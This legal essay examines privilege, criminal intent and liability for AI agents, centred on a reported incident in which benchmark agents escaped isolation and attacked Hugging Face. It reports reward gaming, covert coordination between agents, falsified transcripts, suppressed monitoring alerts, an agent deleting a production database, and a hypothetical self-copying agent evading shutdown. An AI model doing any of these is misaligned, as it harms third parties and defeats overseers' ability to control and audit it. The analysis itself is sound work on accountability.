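| Recording the work | A few notes, usually work product | A log of every search, file and draft, probably work product |

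Attribution works well here because attorney-client privilege has long covered lawyers' clerks and assistants. Rakoff's remark about a trained professional supports this, and courts generally protect the research lawyers do on commercial databases. The agent doesn't need its own privilege because the secrets belong to the client.

An agent, unlike a paralegal, can't promise to keep a secret or lose its job for breaking that promise, so the court in *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a trademark case in Kansas, had to find a substitute. The defendant, Alan Tillman, had no lawyer and let OpenAI's Codex agent work in a folder on his computer that held Airbnb's confidential files. A court order required anyone submitting such files to an AI tool to first certify in writing that the tool was secure, that outsiders couldn't see the files and that the user could delete them from the tool. Tillman told Airbnb's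 lawyers that nothing had been uploaded.

On December 2, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that giving the agent access to the files was the same as submitting them (Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Tillman had admitted that he could erase his own copies but couldn't vouch for OpenAI's retention and backup systems. The judge barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material but refused to ban AI from the whole case. That is sensible, because the risk came from the copies OpenAI might keep. *Morgan* deals with the same risk by allowing confidential data only in tools whose providers have agreed by contract not to train on it (Smith (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point*). Large firms can negotiate such contracts more easily than people who represent themselves.

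Agents also leave much fuller records than people do. In a pollution case in Connecticut, the historian Naomi Oreskes was an expert witness for an environmental group, and her research assistant used GPT-4o to pick out the documents she should read. In November 2026 Judge Vernon Oliver ordered the group to disclose the prompts, because they were part of the basis for her opinions. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that nobody had kept a complete set. If Oreskes had explained what she wanted in conversation, there would have been no prompts to disclose. The ruling covers experts who testify, who have to explain their methods anyway, so it doesn't extend to a lawyer's paralegal.

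A lawyer's agent might also email the summary to the landlord by mistake. Federal rules generally preserve protection after an accidental disclosure in litigation if the lawyer took reasonable precautions and acted promptly to fix the error. Those precautions would include limiting the agent's permissions, so a lawyer who let it email anyone without approval might lose the protection.

### Somewhere for an agent to confess

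Suppose the agent finds a password in one of the 400 emails and uses it to open the landlord's private files. A paralegal who did that could consult her own lawyer in confidence. One proposal is to give agents a similar protection by letting them report their own wrongdoing to a person or office without being penalised. Since the 1970s American pilots have been able to report their own accidental violations to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if they report promptly, though not for crimes.

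A safe channel for confession can't replace good monitoring. For an agent, the penalty that matters is probably a lower score in training. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent gains 5 points by breaking in, because the files are useful, and loses 10 if reviewers discover it. If they discover one break-in in five, hiding earns 3 points on average. An agent that loses 10 points whenever it confesses will learn to hide. Confessing would have to leave it more than 3 points ahead to beat hiding, but then it would score better by breaking in and confessing than by behaving. With these figures, leniency works only when reviewers discover more than half of the hidden break-ins. Hiding then loses points on average, so a smaller net loss for confessing encourages reports without rewarding break-ins.

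It also matters who receives an agent's confession. When employees report misconduct to their company's lawyers so that the company can get legal advice, the reports are privileged. If an agent's reports had the same protection, the company could learn of a break-in and tell nobody. If the reports went straight to a regulator, people would be reluctant to tell the agent anything. A reasonable compromise would be to send the reports to someone in the company with the authority to stop the agent, and to allow the log of the agent's actions as evidence but not its confession.

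Companies already have some reason to listen when their agents disclose problems. On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors that covers companies that develop or use AI. Under this guidance, detecting a problem early enough to fix and report it can "strongly support" a finding that a company's controls worked, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). This favours a company whose agent discloses problems over one whose agent has learned not to.

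### Candour and the missing log

Secrecy probably makes some users more candid, although nobody has measured by how much. Many people already use chatbots without a privilege. Rakoff cites a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for one AI platform, but that figure doesn't show what users leave out. A tenant who fears that her landlord will read the conversation may not mention the vent, and the agent will then give her bad advice.

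The same secrecy can hide what an agent did to other people. The new Justice Department guidance tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people told an AI system to do and what it then did, including as evidence of what the company knew. It singles out zero data retention, in which the AI provider doesn't store prompts or answers. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026) reports that prosecutors should consider whether choosing zero data retention was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. The guidance creates no new duty to keep records.

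Courts that handle confidential files are pushing companies toward providers that store nothing, since those are the easiest to vouch for. A company can meet that demand and still preserve a record by having the provider delete its copies and keeping its own log of the agent's actions. It may prefer to keep neither the copies nor a log, or to send the agent's work through its lawyers and claim that all of it is privileged. Courts already reject that claim when the real purpose of the work is business, but they need records to determine the purpose.

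Treating the two kinds of record differently would help. The tenant's questions about eviction would stay secret, but the log showing that her agent opened the landlord's files would not, even if she had asked for legal help in the same conversation. Where the two are mixed, a judge could read them privately first, as the Texas judge did. This approach also requires a penalty for having no log. Federal courts usually punish the loss of electronic evidence only if the company should already have expected a lawsuit, so a company that deletes every log after a day may avoid punishment. If courts instead presumed the worst about an agent's actions when its operator had chosen to keep no record, deleting the logs would no longer be the safe choice.

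## Crimes and wrongs that depend on a guilty mind

Suppose the lawyer keeps the log, and it shows that her agent found a password in an email and used it to open the landlord's private files. A paralegal who did that could face criminal charges, because US law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. But the lawyer only wanted a summary of 400 emails, and an AI agent has no intent that the law recognises, so perhaps nobody has committed a crime.

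### Four grades of fault

Lawyers call the mental element of a crime *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many states have drawn on, divides it into four grades:

| Grade | State of mind | A contractor who cuts a gas pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the result | Digs there in order to cut off a neighbour's gas |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain of the result | Only wants a trench, but knows the pipe runs across it |
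| Recklessness | Knows of a serious, unjustified risk and goes ahead | Knows there may well be a pipe and doesn't check the map |
| Negligence | Should know of the risk but doesn't | Never thinks about pipes, though any competent contractor would |

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness depend on what the contractor was thinking. Negligence is an objective standard that compares him with a reasonable contractor. Criminal negligence requires a much worse lapse than the ordinary carelessness for which a neighbour could sue him. If he checked the official map and the map was wrong, it was an accident, and he has not committed a crime that requires any of these four kinds of fault.

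The classic American case is *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Joseph Morissette collected rusting practice-bomb casings from an Air Force range in Michigan and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge wouldn't let the jurors consider that, and they convicted him of stealing government property. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Gervais and Nay explain in *The Phantom Agent* that juries can't observe a mind directly, so they usually infer intent from the circumstances. Morissette had loaded the casings in broad daylight, which suggests he didn't think he was stealing.

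The guilty-mind requirement lets people avoid prison by choosing not to do wrong, instead of relying on luck. It also protects lawful conduct that is close to being illegal. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must prove the person was at least reckless about whether the words would be taken as threats. The Court reasoned that people would otherwise hold back lawful speech for fear of being prosecuted.

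### When nobody meant it

An AI agent creates a gap in the law when its user wants something lawful and the agent chooses an unlawful way to get it. If the user wants the crime, existing law already covers it. A lawyer who tells her agent to break into a landlord's files is as guilty as if she had done it herself, just as a smuggler is guilty when his courier thinks the parcel contains books.

Companies have no minds either, but American courts have convicted them of crimes for more than a century by treating an employee's intent as the company's. Some courts have also added together what several employees knew. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that this method still requires a guilty human. If an AI agent does all the work in which an employee might once have formed a guilty intent, the court has no guilty intent to attribute to the company.

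When an automated system causes harm, blame may fall on the person nearest to it. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. The charge wasn't arbitrary, since federal investigators had found that the driver was distracted. But the driver hadn't designed the car, and if Uber had sent it out without a driver, prosecutors might have had no one to charge.

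### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, from the software it was attacking. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based partly on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI shared, describes what happened next:

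1. Some agents had tasks that were impossible, which nobody had intended, and they looked for ways to cheat.
2. They discovered one another through a shared system for installing software and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
3. They worked out how to produce the flags, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject a flag obtained in an unintended way.
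4. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents noted in their recorded reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to KQED's summary of OpenAI's account, the models reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the test's answers. METR thinks the answers mattered less than the scoring. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better score, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

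Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law would be clear if a person had done the hacking, but that nobody can yet say who is liable when an autonomous agent does it. That is roughly right for hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires intentional entry. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling that Perplexity's Assistant is a tool, not a person, the accused would have to be OpenAI or someone who works there. Prosecutors would need to prove that somebody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers, and there is no public evidence that anyone did. Proving recklessness wouldn't be enough, because even the version of the offence that covers reckless damage requires intentional entry. Zweifel-Keegan likewise suggests in *A view from DC* that criminal hacking laws may not reach as far as consumer protection law.

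California chose laws that avoid the question of a guilty mind. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during experiments while assuring the public that it kept strict control, and learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

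California alleges in its complaint that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Those verbs describe different grades of fault, since an engineer who saw the signs and carried on was probably reckless, while one who never saw them was at most negligent. California can leave both possibilities open because its unfair competition law doesn't require intent. A public nuisance claim may require more. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the companies had actually known of the hazard, which may be one reason the state repeatedly alleges that OpenAI knew.

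California wants court orders, repayment of losses and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as a violation. It would be $1.75 million if each of the 700 attacking agents counted once, but $2.5 billion if the court counted a million misled customers instead.

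### Judging the conduct instead of the mind

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would stop looking for a guilty mind in these cases. They reason that subjective tests exist to protect human liberty and to keep people from being frightened out of innocent conduct. An AI program has no liberty to protect and doesn't hold back out of fear of a lawsuit. They conclude that the law should rely on two devices it already uses for people and companies.

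One approach is for courts to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other is to judge the conduct of the people who design, maintain or use the program. Where a person would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, they would be liable for failing to take reasonable care. Where the law already requires reasonable care or sets a stricter standard, that standard would also apply to AI. Nobody should be held to a lower standard because they replaced a human agent with software.

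The two devices could lead to opposite results for the Hugging Face break-in. Breaking in was the obvious consequence of what the agents did, so a court would presume that they intended it. If the court then attributed that intent to OpenAI, the company would be guilty of intentional hacking even if its containment had been excellent. Under a test of reasonable care, the court would decide whether the containment was good enough for models that can hack and whose safeguards OpenAI had removed. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI would have trouble passing that test. Showing that other labs have also lost control of agents would not necessarily excuse it, because American courts have held since the 1930s that a whole industry can be careless.

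Reasonable care is the better test, but it works better in civil cases than in criminal ones. The engineer who decides whether to test a program fears prison, unlike the program, and has the liberty that subjective tests of intent protect. Convicting an engineer of intentional hacking for careless testing would remove the protection Morissette had. Ayres and Balkin mention criminal law but work through only two examples, defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money.

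### Recklessness in deployment

Gervais and Nay reach a similar result by a different argument. They call AI systems phantom agents because the systems affect people's legal rights but can't be held responsible. In their view, the law has always used intent to decide who is bound by a contract, who deserves blame and who owes extra care, so a court can treat an agent's act as intentional for one of those purposes without deciding whether the agent has a mind. The consequences would fall on the humans or companies behind the agent.

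They apply this freely to contracts but not to criminal law, because punishment assumes there is something that can deserve blame. In criminal cases, they would look at the decision to deploy the agent. A developer who knows that a system behaves unpredictably and releases it into a dangerous setting without adequate safeguards may be reckless, even if nobody foresaw the particular harm.

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to show what developers can now be expected to know. In one, an agent had to set up a working web server despite missing software, permission errors and other faults. In 50 trials it never switched to a different goal, and it almost always tried a new method instead of repeating a failed one. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences and invented budget limits and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions.

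These results are weak evidence of recklessness. Customers want an agent that repairs a server to be persistent, and persistence doesn't show that the agent would break the law to finish. Human negotiators also bluff about their budgets, often lawfully. The AI coding tool Claude Code designed, ran and initially evaluated the experiments with little human steering, which makes independent checking more important. The argument would also make almost everyone who uses an agent reckless if knowing that agents are persistent were enough. If the law requires knowledge of a more specific danger, prosecutors still have to find out what particular people knew.

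For OpenAI, the events before the attack matter more than any general experiment. METR's investigation covered "precursor activity" in a period starting on June 26, and the ExploitGym runs behind the attack began on July 7. A prosecutor would want to know who at OpenAI had noticed that activity by then. Refusing to look might not help the company, because courts can treat wilful blindness (deliberate ignorance) as knowledge. Gervais and Nay would let courts infer wilful blindness when a company could have stress-tested its system and chose not to. But under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so a company that merely neglected to monitor its agents doesn't meet the test.

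Even with proof of recklessness, prosecutors would need a crime to charge. The Model Penal Code's offence of reckless endangerment covers risks of death or serious injury, which doesn't fit an attack on a data company. Gervais and Nay suggest new offences for creating unjustifiable risks with badly controlled AI, whether or not harm follows. A narrow one could work, such as a ban on running agents unmonitored and with their safeguards off if they can break into outside systems. A general offence of "dangerous deployment" would leave developers unsure what is illegal, and Gervais and Nay want criminal law to remain a last resort.

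### The agent's record as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang would use the agent's behaviour as evidence about the people who built and ran it. They call this operational agency. A court would examine three features of the system, each of which stands in for something the law usually looks for in a person:

| Feature of the system | Stands in for | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | The agents pursued a passing score, even on impossible tasks |
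| Predictive processing | Foresight | Their reasoning recognised that the attack was outside the task |
| Safety architecture | Reasonable care | Agents meant to be isolated could communicate, and OpenAI had allegedly removed safeguards |

The court would then draw a graph connecting the agents to the developers, deployers and users whose choices shaped them, and use it to divide responsibility. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can say she only asked for a report, and the developer can say it only supplied a general-purpose tool. A graph would show who let the agent launch others and who could have limited what they copied. In the Uber case, it would have included the company's design choices as well as the driver's distraction.

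An agent foreseeing something doesn't mean its developer did, though. The transcripts show that agents recognised the attack as out of bounds, but not that any engineer expected it. They are better evidence of what OpenAI could have built. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a page discussing METR's report, quotes the reasoning of one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A plaintiff could argue from this that better training would have made more agents refuse, which would support a finding of negligence rather than intent.

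Agents can also corrupt the evidence. METR found that some had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages, where the command shown wasn't the one the agent ran. METR had so much material that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as often unreliable. A court would face the same difficulty, with a defendant's lawyers disputing every step. Operational agency therefore needs records that the agents can't alter.

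### Liability without fault

An employer usually pays for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. Officials from several states have described the intrusion in similar terms, writing in a letter to OpenAI that "OpenAI's agent" had escaped the test and attacked Hugging Face. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) published the letter in August. But an employer is normally liable only if the employee committed a wrong. If that wrong requires intent, an AI agent can't commit it, so a court would first have to presume the intent, as Ayres and Balkin propose. OpenAI would then owe Hugging Face what it would owe if 700 employees had broken in while doing their jobs.

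Strict liability avoids the question of a guilty mind, since it doesn't depend on intent or care. Courts already apply it to people who use explosives, because blasting is dangerous even when done carefully. Testing agents' hacking skills with the safeguards off somewhat resembles blasting, because the company chooses the activity and profits from it while strangers bear much of the risk.

Strict liability would let Hugging Face recover the cost of investigating and repairing the damage without having to prove what OpenAI's monitoring staff saw. A claim for trespass to its computers would generally require proof of intentional interference, and courts often reject negligence claims between strangers when the only loss is financial.

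Legislators can also choose something in between. In December 2023 Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced a bill on AI in finance that did not become law. As Ayres and Balkin describe it, the bill would have dropped the state-of-mind requirement for securities violations and imposed strict liability unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. In practice that is a negligence rule under which the company must prove it took care. It suits AI agents well because the company holds the records.

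Criminal law allows strict liability too, mostly for offences with light penalties. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse. His position made him responsible for preventing the violation, and he was fined $50 on each of five counts. Intentionally damaging a computer, by contrast, can bring ten years in prison. A legislature could reasonably let courts fine a company for an agent's intrusion without proof of fault, but it shouldn't let them imprison anyone on that basis.

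### Convicting the agent

In a 2019 article, *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch asked whether courts should convict an AI itself when it causes a harm that looks like a crime but that nobody can trace to a guilty human. They argued that a conviction could express public condemnation and recognise what the victims had suffered, and might make developers more careful if they stood to lose a valuable system. They thought the objection that an AI has no mind was less decisive than it looks, since courts already convict corporations. But they concluded that the drawbacks were too great, partly because conviction might require some form of legal personhood. They thought modest changes to the criminal law for humans, together with wider civil liability, could achieve most of the same benefits.

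The Hugging Face case supports their conclusion, because it isn't clear what a court would convict. Many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and the attack wound down after that. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and other copies of those models had taken no part. Deleting a model would mostly punish OpenAI and any customers who relied on the model. If the model is dangerous, a court could order OpenAI to withdraw or retrain it without a criminal trial of the software. Gervais and Nay add that an AI agent can reappear in another form, so punishing it afterwards has little effect.

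### The Federal Trade Commission's position

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejects the idea that an agent can take the blame. In a speech in Austin on September 25, 2026, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*, describes the speech as a warning that human operators are accountable. Five days later, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press,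 2026, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*).

Ferguson's factual claim is too broad, because the Hugging Face transcripts show agents knowingly going beyond their task. Brinsa describes a smaller example from April. A coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, ran into a credentials problem and decided to fix it. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database in about nine seconds, against explicit safety rules. Ferguson's legal conclusion still holds in that case, because people had left the token, which could be used to delete everything, where the agent could find it, and had not required confirmation before its use.

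Ferguson took a narrower view of developer liability in 2024, when he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He would have held Rytr liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the tool to break the law. Punishing a company because someone might misuse its product, he wrote, "threatens to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers" (quoted in Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*). The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

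The two positions are consistent. Rytr's customers decided whether to post fake reviews, so it made sense to ask what Rytr knew about them. At Hugging Face, OpenAI had built the agents and was running them itself, so the harm did not depend on a customer's decision.

### False statements about public figures

Defamation law raises the same problem outside criminal law. An American public figure who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Supreme Court adopted this rule for public officials in 1964, in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, so that people wouldn't be afraid to criticise them. Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence.

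Suppose the tenant's agent, while posting a complaint about mould, invents a claim that the mayor took money from the landlord. If a reporter had made up the same story, the mayor would have a strong case. But the tenant never reads the post and nobody at the developer sees it, so none of them knows that the agent has made a false claim.

*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how hard such a claim can be to win. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary included a false claim that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. The journalist hadn't believed the answer, and ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could make mistakes. Walters also couldn't show that OpenAI had been negligent, or that anyone there knew this particular statement was probably false, rather than just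 that the model sometimes invents facts.

Ayres and Balkin would treat the model as a badly designed product instead of comparing it to a reporter. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, test for defamatory output, filter it and fix problems as they appear. A warning wouldn't excuse a poor design. The mayor could then win by proving negligence, even though a newspaper that was equally careless would be protected.

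They consider the objection that readers would lose useful information, and point out that courts don't excuse a knowing lie just because readers wanted to hear it. But *Sullivan* protects readers by making it safe to publish criticism that may contain an honest mistake. A developer that fears a negligence suit from every politician could train its model to say nothing unfavourable about any of them. To reduce that danger, courts could require public figures to prove a serious failure by the developer, such as skipping a cheap and effective check or leaving a false answer uncorrected after a complaint.

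Users need a different rule because they are people, and the threat of a lawsuit can silence them. Ayres and Balkin would expect users to check AI output and not to publish what they "reasonably should know" is false. For statements about public figures, that standard is stricter than the one in *Sullivan*. It would be better to ask whether the user was reckless in letting the agent publish. The Supreme Court held in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) that failing to investigate doesn't by itself prove actual malice, but that deliberately avoiding the truth can. Someone who knows that an agent invents accusations and lets it post them unread has arguably avoided the truth deliberately. The ordinary protection would still cover someone who reads the post and honestly believes it.

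### When ignorance pays

If liability depends on what a company knew, the company can profit by not monitoring its agents. In an invented example, a company's tests carry a 2% chance each year of an intrusion that costs outsiders $50 million, for an expected harm of $1 million a year. Monitoring costs $200,000 and prevents nine in ten intrusions, which cuts the expected harm to $100,000, but it also produces alerts that would prove the company knew its agents could escape.

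| Rule | Company's yearly cost without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Pays only if it knew of the danger | $0 | $300,000 |
| Pays if it took too little care | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Always pays | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |

Under the knowledge test, a company that cares only about money will skip the monitoring that would prevent $900,000 of harm. It saves money by leaving the risk to others, like the credit-reporting company whose agent the law excused. The monitoring would be worth buying under either a negligence rule or strict liability.

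Strict liability can also stop useful work. If the tests are worth $250,000 a year to the company but cost it $300,000 under strict liability, even with monitoring, the company will cancel them. If the tests also uncover software flaws whose repair saves the public $2 million, cancelling them would leave everyone worse off except the few companies that agents might have attacked. Under a negligence rule, the company would pay $200,000 and continue testing, but the potential victims would bear the remaining $100,000 of expected harm. A legislature that wants both the tests and compensation could keep strict liability and subsidize the research. For everyday agents that book travel or answer email, where the possible harm is smaller, negligence is probably enough.

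The rules also affect what companies disclose. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's admissions against it, including the 80 losses of control. Boone reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. While writing its report, METR worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators again. If an agent's written reasoning becomes the main evidence of what its developer should have foreseen, developers may prefer agents that write down less of their reasoning.

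California could reduce that incentive by seeking smaller penalties for incidents that a company discovers and reports before anyone else does. The attack on Hugging Face wouldn't qualify, because Hugging Face discovered it first.

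## Requiring agents to obey the law

A penalty reaches a company only after its agent has done harm and someone has noticed. Legislators could also act earlier, by requiring developers to build agents that refuse to break the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue for this in detail. They want agents to be loyal to their principals, "but only within the bounds of the law". Their proposal concerns future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Their case is strongest for agents that exercise government power.

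### Duties without rights

A program can't owe legal duties at present, so an AI agent can't break the law. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) likens telling AIs to follow the law to telling cows or rocks to follow it.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors". A legal actor is anything that has legal duties and whose acts the law treats as its own, whether or not it has rights. Small children are roughly the opposite, since they have many rights and few duties. An agent could have a duty not to defraud a customer without having the right to own property or sue.

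The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's Assistant a tool. People don't usually expect tools to have duties, but *Law-Following AI* argues that if a knife could tell when its owner was about to stab someone, and could pull in its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Human agents already have a similar duty. They must obey only lawful instructions, and a bookkeeper who falsifies accounts is liable even if the boss ordered it. If software takes over the bookkeeper's job without that duty, the boss gains a worker with no obligation to refuse illegal orders.

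Suppose a prison warden wants to punish a prisoner for disrespect, so she forges a doctor's note that stops his daily medicine, and his eyesight suffers permanent damage. He can sue her under a federal civil rights law. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, he can't sue the agent, because that law covers only a "person". Suing the state or the medical staff may also fail, because the state may be immune and the agent deceived the staff. He could try to sue the officials who installed the agent, but he would have to prove that they themselves knew of the danger and ignored it.

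Imposing a legal duty on the agent wouldn't compensate the prisoner, since the agent has no money. O'Keefe and colleagues would instead keep agents out of such jobs unless someone has shown that they follow the law. They also suggest that Congress could let victims sue the federal government when its AI agents break the law.

If agents have legal duties, companies might try to avoid liability by blaming the agents, as Air Canada did with its chatbot. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an agent's duties would add to the responsibilities of developers and users, not replace them. A statute should make this explicit.

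If agents had legal duties, a judge could also coherently excuse an agent from one, though nothing would require the judge to do so.

### The AI henchman

An agent that simply serves its principal will weigh the penalty for breaking a law against the benefit to its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues call such an agent an AI henchman. It may obey many laws, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but only because getting caught would hurt its principal.

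In an invented example, a false safety report would save a company $40,000, and the company has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $100,000. The expected fine is $10,000, so a henchman files the false report. If the fine were $500,000, the expected fine would be $50,000 and the henchman would tell the truth. A law-following agent tells the truth in both cases. Some of the models Okamoto and colleagues tested behaved more like henchmen, since they complied less once they learned the fine was small.

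AI henchmen, meaning agents willing to break the law for the people they serve, would be more useful to criminals than human accomplices. They wouldn't testify in exchange for a shorter sentence, their owners might be able to erase their memories, and they could hide a crime even from the person who profits from it. Ordinary customers might want them too, because an agent that breaks a few rules gets more done. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore expect developers to sell AI henchmen unless the law discourages it.

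### Permission that depends on compliance

Under this proposal, the freedom to use an agent would depend on how the agent behaves. For high-stakes work, a developer or government department would have to test the agent and reach a minimum score before deploying it. Other privileges could carry the same condition:

- A person could cancel a disadvantageous contract that a henchman had talked them into.
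- An official decision by an AI agent would have no legal effect unless someone had shown beforehand that the agent follows the law.
- Government agents could refuse to deal with other agents that lack proof of compliance.

A legislature could extend this to shopping agents, for example by giving them a claim to enter online shops only if they pass a test of whether they avoid fraud and respect spending limits. O'Keefe and colleagues are less sure about private agents, because a licensing system could slow innovation and restrict personal freedom. They suggest developers could instead disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably.

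The minimum score would have to depend on how widely the agent is used. Suppose an agent obeys the law in 99% of the situations where breaking it would help its user. An employee with that record who faced two such situations a week would break the law about once a year. If a million people used the agent and each put it in that position twice a week, it would break the law 20,000 times a week.

### Would a human have broken the law?

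Anyone who tests an agent has to decide what counts as breaking a law written for people. O'Keefe describes two methods. Under the "actual approach", agents have real duties, so an agent breaks the law in the same sense as a person does. Under the "fictive approach", the law stays as it is, and the tester considers whether a human who did the same thing would have broken it.

The fictive approach needs no new legal category. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use similar wording, referring to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. The approach works well for most of what agents do now. If an agent sends a customer a forged invoice, for example, a court can easily imagine a clerk sending it.

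Comparing an agent's act to a human's works less well when no human could perform the act. Suppose an agent preparing an insurer's accounts learns that its server will shut down at midnight, so it copies itself to a rented server and finishes the work there. A court could compare it to an accountant who took the files home, one who brought in an assistant without permission, or, since the developer owns the model, one who stole valuable software. The agent's act resembles all three, but they have different legal consequences. None of them captures the main danger, which is that the copy could keep running after the insurer switched off the original.

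Erasing memory is a slightly easier case to judge. People don't commit a crime by forgetting, but someone who shreds papers to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison. An agent that deletes its stored notes during an investigation is much closer to shredding. But if the developer built the agent to start each task with an empty memory, the loss looks more like forgetting, even though investigators may lose the same evidence. A court could decide on the basis that the law against shredding exists to protect evidence, but it would then be relying more on the law's purpose than on the comparison with a human.

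O'Keefe, who co-wrote *Law-Following AI*, gives these reasons for preferring real duties and adds two more. First, legislators may want rules that only an AI could break, such as a ban on copying itself without permission, and the fictive approach cannot cover violations that no human could commit. Second, real duties would let courts hold employers liable for an agent's wrongs under the existing rule.

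These arguments are good but not decisive. Legislators could put an AI-only rule on the developer, just as leash laws bind dog owners. They could also make employers liable for an agent's acts that would be wrongs if a human did them, as O'Keefe accepts. Courts could use the fictive approach for familiar acts such as fraud, and legislators could write specific rules for copying and record-keeping. Giving agents real duties would be worthwhile where no human or company is likely to answer for the agent, as in the prison.

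### When the law is unclear or unjust

Suppose a city forbids landlords to reject tenants because of their source of income. A landlord tells an AI agent to screen 200 applicants for a flat that rents for $2,000 a month and to reject anyone who earns less than three times the rent. One applicant earns $1,800 a month and has a housing voucher that pays $1,500 of the rent. She earns more than three times her $500 share but much less than three times the full rent. No court has decided whether rejecting her would be legal.

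The agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but every copy of the agent could then act on the same eccentric reading. It could instead predict what a court would decide. *Law-Following AI* describes advantages to prediction but notes that some legal questions never reach a court. In making that prediction, the agent also must not count on hiding evidence or bribing the judge.

If the agent refuses the whole job, the landlord loses its help with all 200 applications over a doubt that affects a few. It would do better to finish the clear cases, set aside the applicants with vouchers and ask the landlord how to handle them. Kolt and colleagues note that human agents sometimes have a duty to seek clarification. Asking also helps with the problem of the guilty mind, because a landlord who has read the warning can't later say he never thought about the risk.

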